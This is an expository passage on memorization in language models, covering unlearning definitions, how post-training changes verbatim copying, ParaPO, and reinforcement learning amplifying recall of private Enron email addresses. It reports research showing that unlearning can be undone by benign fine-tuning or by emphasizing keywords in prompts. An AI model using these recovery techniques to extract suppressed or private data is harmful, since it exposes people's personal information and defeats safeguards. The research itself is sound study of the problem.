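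Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, give a precise definition of removal. Take a fact that nobody could guess, such as whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. A procedure has removed the fact if the final weights would be no different, apart from random variation, had the answer been the other year. In symbols,

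$$I(U(\theta);\, Y) = 0$$

where $Y$ is the answer, $\theta$ is the original weights, $U(\theta)$ is the weights after the procedure, and $I$ is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another.

Nobody can check this directly for a large model, so researchers look for signs that the information is still there:

- A different prompt or decoding method brings the text back.
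- Further training on material that doesn't contain the text brings it back.
- The model still gives the text a higher probability than a matched model that never trained on it.

Any of these shows that removal was incomplete. Failing to find them is weaker evidence, because another prompt might still work.

### How rewards change a model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) has three steps. Developers first fine-tune a model on examples of the task. They then train a second network, the reward model, to predict how people would rate a response. Finally, they use the reward model's scores for reinforcement learning. The objective in this last step is to maximize

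$$\text{average reward} - \alpha \times \text{KL}(\text{new model} \,\|\, \text{starting model})$$

The second term, the KL penalty, grows as the model's probabilities move away from those it had before reinforcement learning. A large $\alpha$ keeps the model close to its starting point, which probably preserves much of what it has memorized.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. It needs neither a reward model nor newly generated answers, as *Large Language Models* (2026) explains. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final answer to a math problem is correct.

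None of these objectives refers to the pre-training text, so a memorized passage becomes less probable only if the model outputs it and gets a low score, if it appears as a rejected response, or if other changes to the model happen to lower its probability.

### Copying before and after post-training

In *ParaPO*, Chen, Brahman and colleagues (2025) measured copying in Llama 3.1 8B and in two assistants built from it with Tulu, an openly documented post-training recipe. They gave each model the opening of a web or book passage and counted the continuation as copied if its Rouge-L score exceeded 0.5, a much looser criterion than an exact match. For stories, poems and speeches, they measured the share of 11-grams (sequences of 11 words or word pieces) that also appear in the Pile. They also asked the models to recite the openings of public-domain books and poems, given only the title and author.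 All figures are percentages.

| Model | Web passages copied | Book passages copied | 11-grams found in the Pile | Quotations recited on request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 33.4 | 16.0 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| After instruction tuning | 22.1 | 1.8 | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| After preference training and reinforcement learning too | 19.9 | 1.2 | 8.7 | 28.0 |

Most of the drop for web and book passages came from instruction tuning. This stage uses the same next-token loss as pre-training, so rewards can't explain that part of the drop. In creative writing, most of the drop came later, during preference training and reinforcement learning.

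The last column suggests that the text was still in the weights. The assistants completed far fewer book passages than the base model, but they recited slightly more quotations when asked. Assistants follow such requests better, which could hide some memory loss, and the quotations and passages came from different works. Even so, large-scale erasure would be a surprising explanation. A simpler one is that assistants are less likely to continue a page when given part of it.

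### Making paraphrases more probable

Ordinary post-training reduces copying as a side effect. Chen and colleagues developed ParaPO, short for paraphrase preference optimization, to reduce it deliberately. They tested the model on a million web documents and kept the 16,000 passages that it reproduced most closely. A larger model then paraphrased each one. In DPO training, the paraphrase served as the preferred text and the original as the rejected text. The loss for an original $x$ and its paraphrase $y$ is

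$$L = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y)}{P_{\text{old}}(y)} - \beta \log \frac{P_{\text{new}}(x)}{P_{\text{old}}(x)}\right)$$

where $P_{\text{old}}$ is the probability before this training, $\beta$ is a scaling factor, and $\sigma$ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. At the start both fractions are 1, so the loss is log 2, or 0.69. Suppose training doubles the paraphrase's probability and divides the original's by ten. With $\beta$ set to 0.1, the loss falls to 0.55.

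The loss depends only on how much the two probabilities change relative to each other, so training can lower it without removing the original text from the model. If the probability of a 50-token passage falls from 0.5 to one in a million, users will almost never see the passage, but its probability is still 10¹⁵ times the threshold that Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues used as evidence of memorization in *The Da Vinci Code*.

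The next table compares ParaPO with other ways of training the base model, again in percent. Gradient ascent is an unlearning method, which here trained the model to make the test books less probable. (The base figure for books differs slightly from the one above because the paper reports both.)

| Training added to Llama 3.1 8B | Web passages | Book passages | 11-grams in the Pile | Quotations on request |
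|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 33.4 | 15.6 | 17.3 | 26.5 |
| Next-token training on the paraphrases | 31.9 | 11.8 | 17.8 | 20.0 |
| ParaPO on randomly chosen passages | 24.4 | 12.6 | 15.2 | 15.5 |
| ParaPO on memorized passages | 21.6 | 1.6 | 12.9 | 1.5 |
| Gradient ascent on the test books | 28.2 | 0.4 | 16.9 | 17.0 |

ParaPO cut book copying from 15.6% to 1.6%, even though none of the test passages were in its training pairs. The model must have learned something general about memorized text, since training on web passages could hardly have erased the wording of particular books. Passages that the model had originally given a high probability also tended to lose the most probability, including passages not used in training.

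The main drawback was that the model became almost unable to quote, even when a user wanted it to. Its recall of famous openings fell from 26.5% to 1.5%. Its score on school math problems also fell, from 58.0% to 53.5%, and its scores on tests of knowledge and reasoning fell by less.

Chen and colleagues then trained a version of the Tulu assistant to follow an instruction, placed before the user's message, that either allowed or forbade copying. The preferred text in each training pair depended on this instruction. They also mixed in ordinary preference data to protect the model's other abilities. When copying was allowed, the model recited 27.5% of the quotations and copied 16.1% of the web passages. When copying was forbidden, the figures were 10.5% and 7.6%. The weights were the same in both cases, so the model must still have stored much of the text it left out when copying was forbidden.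 Chen and colleagues also conclude that the model retains its verbatim memory.

### Memorized text that comes back

Reward-based training might also make memorized text more accessible. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) trained assistants with reinforcement learning on about a thousand harmless factual questions that contained no email addresses or other private information. Before and after training, they tested whether the models could produce the email addresses of 200 Enron employees, excluding addresses that followed an obvious pattern from the person's name.

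| Model | Addresses recalled before | Addresses recalled after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B | 0.5% | 5.0% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 5.0% | 13.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5% | 37.0% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled 31 addresses before the training and 74 after it. The training could not have taught the model these addresses, so they were presumably already in the weights. The model's refusal rate was 8.78% both before and after, which suggests that it had not simply become more willing to answer. Its recall of 100 invented addresses, used as decoys, stayed at zero.

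The decoys show that the models were not matching addresses by wild guessing, but they are an imperfect control. Many combined part of a name with an arbitrary two-digit number, which probably made them harder to guess than some of the real addresses. The researchers also reported the checkpoint with the highest recall, which biases the result toward a large increase. Still, a separate test also found an increase. When asked to list any Enron addresses it knew, DeepSeek-V3.1 produced 50 real ones before training and 83 after, and 82% of its answers were real both times.

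A likely explanation is that rewards for recalling rare facts improved recall in general. The effect of reinforcement learning on copying therefore depends on which behavior is rewarded.

The same pattern appears with books. Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) report in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* that instruction tuning suppressed most of the book text that the base Llama 3.1 405B model could reproduce, and that further fine-tuning restored much of it.

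These experiments concern text that a model can recite, but Banaei and colleagues looked for much fainter traces. They took the two OLMo 2 1B models from their insertion experiment, one trained on the inserted documents and an otherwise identical one that was not, and gave both the same post-training. The table shows how much of the inserted documents' average gain in log probability, relative to their matched partners, remained after each stage.

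| Stage | Average gain remaining | AUC for one document |
|---|---|---|
| End of pre-training | 100% | 0.767 |
| Instruction tuning | 70% | 0.731 |
| DPO | 90% | 0.708 |
| Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards | 89% | 0.697 |

At the end of pre-training, training on a document once had made a typical 50-token stretch of it about 3 times as probable. After all post-training, the factor was still about 2.7. The effect shrank during instruction tuning and partly recovered during DPO, which suggests that instruction tuning had temporarily compressed some of the differences in probability instead of erasing them.

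Individual documents changed a lot in ways the average doesn't show. A pair's gain before post-training correlated only weakly with its gain afterward (0.32), so some documents may have lost most of their trace while the traces of others grew. The traces were too small for the model to recite the documents, and the result comes from one small model.

Ordinary next-token training on other text weakened these traces more than post-training did. Documents inserted in roughly the first sixth of this pre-training stage kept at most 21% of their peak effect by its end. But post-training is much shorter, so the comparison doesn't show that a reward-based update preserves more than an ordinary one.

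### Does unlearning last?

Unlearning methods try to make a trained model forget chosen material without training a new one. Many use some form of gradient ascent, which reverses the usual training so that the loss on the chosen text rises. Gradient difference adds a second term to protect everything else:

$$L = -L_{\text{forget}} + \alpha L_{\text{retain}}$$

Here $L_{\text{forget}}$ is the loss on the text to be forgotten and $L_{\text{retain}}$ is the loss on text the model should still predict well. Another method, RMU, disturbs the model's hidden states when a prompt concerns the forbidden subject. The survey *SoK* (2025) distinguishes methods intended to remove information from methods intended to suppress it. Suppression methods can also act on the prompt or the output scores. A method intended to remove information may only suppress it.

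Deeb and Roger designed a test for this. They had Llama 3 8B unlearn a set of unrelated facts, then retrained it on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. Learning when one event happened doesn't reveal when another did, so retraining couldn't teach the model the test facts. It could only undo whatever was blocking access to them. The result is a recovery rate:

$$\text{recovery rate} = \frac{\text{accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining}}{\text{accuracy of the original model after the same retraining}}$$

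For facts learned in pre-training, the recovery rate was at least 88% for every tested method that had not badly damaged the model's other knowledge. The questions were multiple-choice, so guessing accounts for part of this. With four options, random guessing would score 25%, which is a recovery rate of 31% if the original model scored 80%. Because 88% is far higher than guessing would produce, most of the information had been hidden, not removed.

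This test uses facts rather than long passages, and many documents may have supported each fact. Unlearning a single rare paragraph could be easier. Deeb and Roger also warn that an unlearning method can look too reliable when it is tested on facts the model was taught just for the test, because knowledge from pre-training seems harder to remove.

Harmless fine-tuning can bring back supposedly forgotten material, sometimes without retraining on related facts. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes several cases. In one, fine-tuning on text about a novel's characters revived passages from the novel. In another, training on subjects such as chemistry undid the unlearning of business questions. According to the paper, a shared topic explains only part of this effect, and similar sentence structure matters more.

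*Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) tested six unlearning methods and found that emphasizing relevant keywords in the prompt recovered much of the supposedly forgotten knowledge. Methods that resisted this tended to damage the model's general abilities, with only a narrow and unstable range between the two outcomes.

*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) offers a possible explanation for why unlearned knowledge can return. Unlearning may make a model express the knowledge less often without changing what it outputs when it does. Later training then only has to make the model express it more often. The theory covers knowledge added by fine-tuning, so it doesn't yet explain why text from pre-training returns.

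Unlearning can still be useful against ordinary copying. In Chen and colleagues' tests, gradient ascent on the target books nearly eliminated copying from them, but copying from web pages fell only from 33.4% to 28.2%. A developer using such a method has to know in advance which texts to target.

### What post-training itself memorizes

Post-training data can include private conversations and expensive expert answers. *Measuring memorization in RLHF for code completion* (Pappu, Porter and colleagues, 2024) tracked a set of synthetic Python programs through each stage of RLHF, mostly with a 1.8-billion-parameter Gemini model. An example counted as memorized if the model completed it with at most 10% edits and a control model that had not seen the example failed to do so.

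"Measuring Memorization in RLHF for Code Completion" first tested whether reinforcement learning erases what a model memorized during earlier fine-tuning. Of 319 memorized programs, 43–47% were still memorized afterward, slightly less than half, although the abstract states that memorized examples remain in the majority of cases. A completion that differed from the training text by 11% would no longer count as memorized, so the test can't measure how much of the loss was removal.

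The strength of the KL penalty mattered more for short private details. Before reinforcement learning, the model reproduced invented file paths containing people's names in 54.8% of completions. The rate didn't change with a strong penalty, but it fell to 46.8% with a weaker one and to 12.6% with a very weak one.

The team then varied where the programs entered the process.

| Use of the data | Share memorized |
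|---|---|
| Direct fine-tuning | 17.6% |
| Training the reward model | 0.9% |
| Prompts for reinforcement learning | Under 0.5% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 2B | 18.2% |
| Direct preference training, Gemma 7B | 19.5% |

The last two rows use different models and IPO, a close relative of DPO, so they are only roughly comparable with the others. The large difference between direct training and the reward model arises because direct training raises the probability of every token in a preferred example, while a reward model passes on only a score for text that the main model has generated. If the score only marks a response right or wrong, it carries at most one bit per response, far less than a model needs to store a passage. This is a reason to prefer RLHF over direct preference training when the preference data is sensitive.

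### Can models memorize reinforcement learning prompts?

Barbero and colleagues seem to contradict the low figure for prompts. They studied Open-Reasoner-Zero 7B, a model trained by reinforcement learning on public math and reasoning problems. The model generated questions when they prompted it with only the formatting that normally precedes one. They found several training questions word for word among 100,000 outputs. Many training questions had also become more probable during reinforcement learning, in some cases rising from about 10⁻¹¹ to 10⁻⁵, or about once in 100,000 attempts.

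The two results are compatible because Pappu and colleagues measured the share of prompts that a model could complete, while Barbero and colleagues asked whether any training questions would appear. If Open-Reasoner-Zero had memorized 0.5% of its 142,770 training questions, that would be about 700, easily enough to produce a few striking examples.

The studies also differ in how they rule out other explanations. Pappu and colleagues excluded any example that the control model could complete. Barbero and colleagues compared the probabilities before and after reinforcement learning, but did not compare them with those of similar questions left out of training, so some of the increase could reflect a general shift toward math questions in this format. The questions were public, so the base model may also have seen some of them in pre-training.

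If reinforcement learning does store prompts, the mechanism is unclear, because the updates normally apply to the model's responses, not the questions. Barbero and colleagues leave this open. One possibility is that responses often restate the question, so rewarding the response also makes the question's wording more probable.

Instruction tuning is a simpler case because the model trains directly on the text. Barbero and colleagues generated about 930,000 examples from an OLMo 2 assistant and used them to train a base model. It performed about as well on most benchmarks as a model trained on the original data, but it scored 50% on a test of following instructions, compared with 66% for the other model. The output is therefore a useful substitute for the data, but a good assistant's output could be useful even if none of it were copied.

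Shi and colleagues found that the type of data matters more than the training stage. The zlib comparison had an average AUC of 0.59 for pre-training data, 0.78 for the later stage that adds curated data, and 0.67 for post-training data. They attribute the highest score to math problems such as those in GSM8K.

### False statements in rewarded answers

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own responses, so the model is most likely to memorize text it generated itself, some of which is false. In *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, Atmakuru and Goyal (2026) studied models that write out their reasoning before answering. A model might write that Mount Everest is in Arizona, correct itself, and then answer the question correctly. The reward depends only on the final answer, but the update makes the whole response more probable, including the false statement.

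Researchers collected false statements from correct responses by six open models and turned them into multiple-choice questions. After a statement had been reinforced, the models chose it an average of 4.83 percentage points more often, compared with 0.17 points for false statements from responses never used in training. The models memorized retracted statements almost as strongly as unretracted ones, with an average difference of 0.08 points.

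The effect was generally strongest for hard questions, probably because of how this kind of reinforcement learning weights responses. The software generates several responses to each question and scales each reward by the group's average and standard deviation:

$$\text{weight} = \frac{\text{reward} - \text{average reward}}{\text{standard deviation of the rewards}}$$

If only one of eight responses is correct, that response has a weight of 2.65. If seven are correct, each has a weight of 0.38. A false statement in the only correct response to a hard question is therefore reinforced about seven times as strongly as one in a correct response to a question the model usually gets right.

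A model that chooses a false statement from a list might not write it unprompted, but the statements' log probabilities also rose after the update, with no comparable rise for statements the models had not trained on. The effect lasted through a second pass over the training questions, and adding a KL penalty reduced it by only about half a percentage point.
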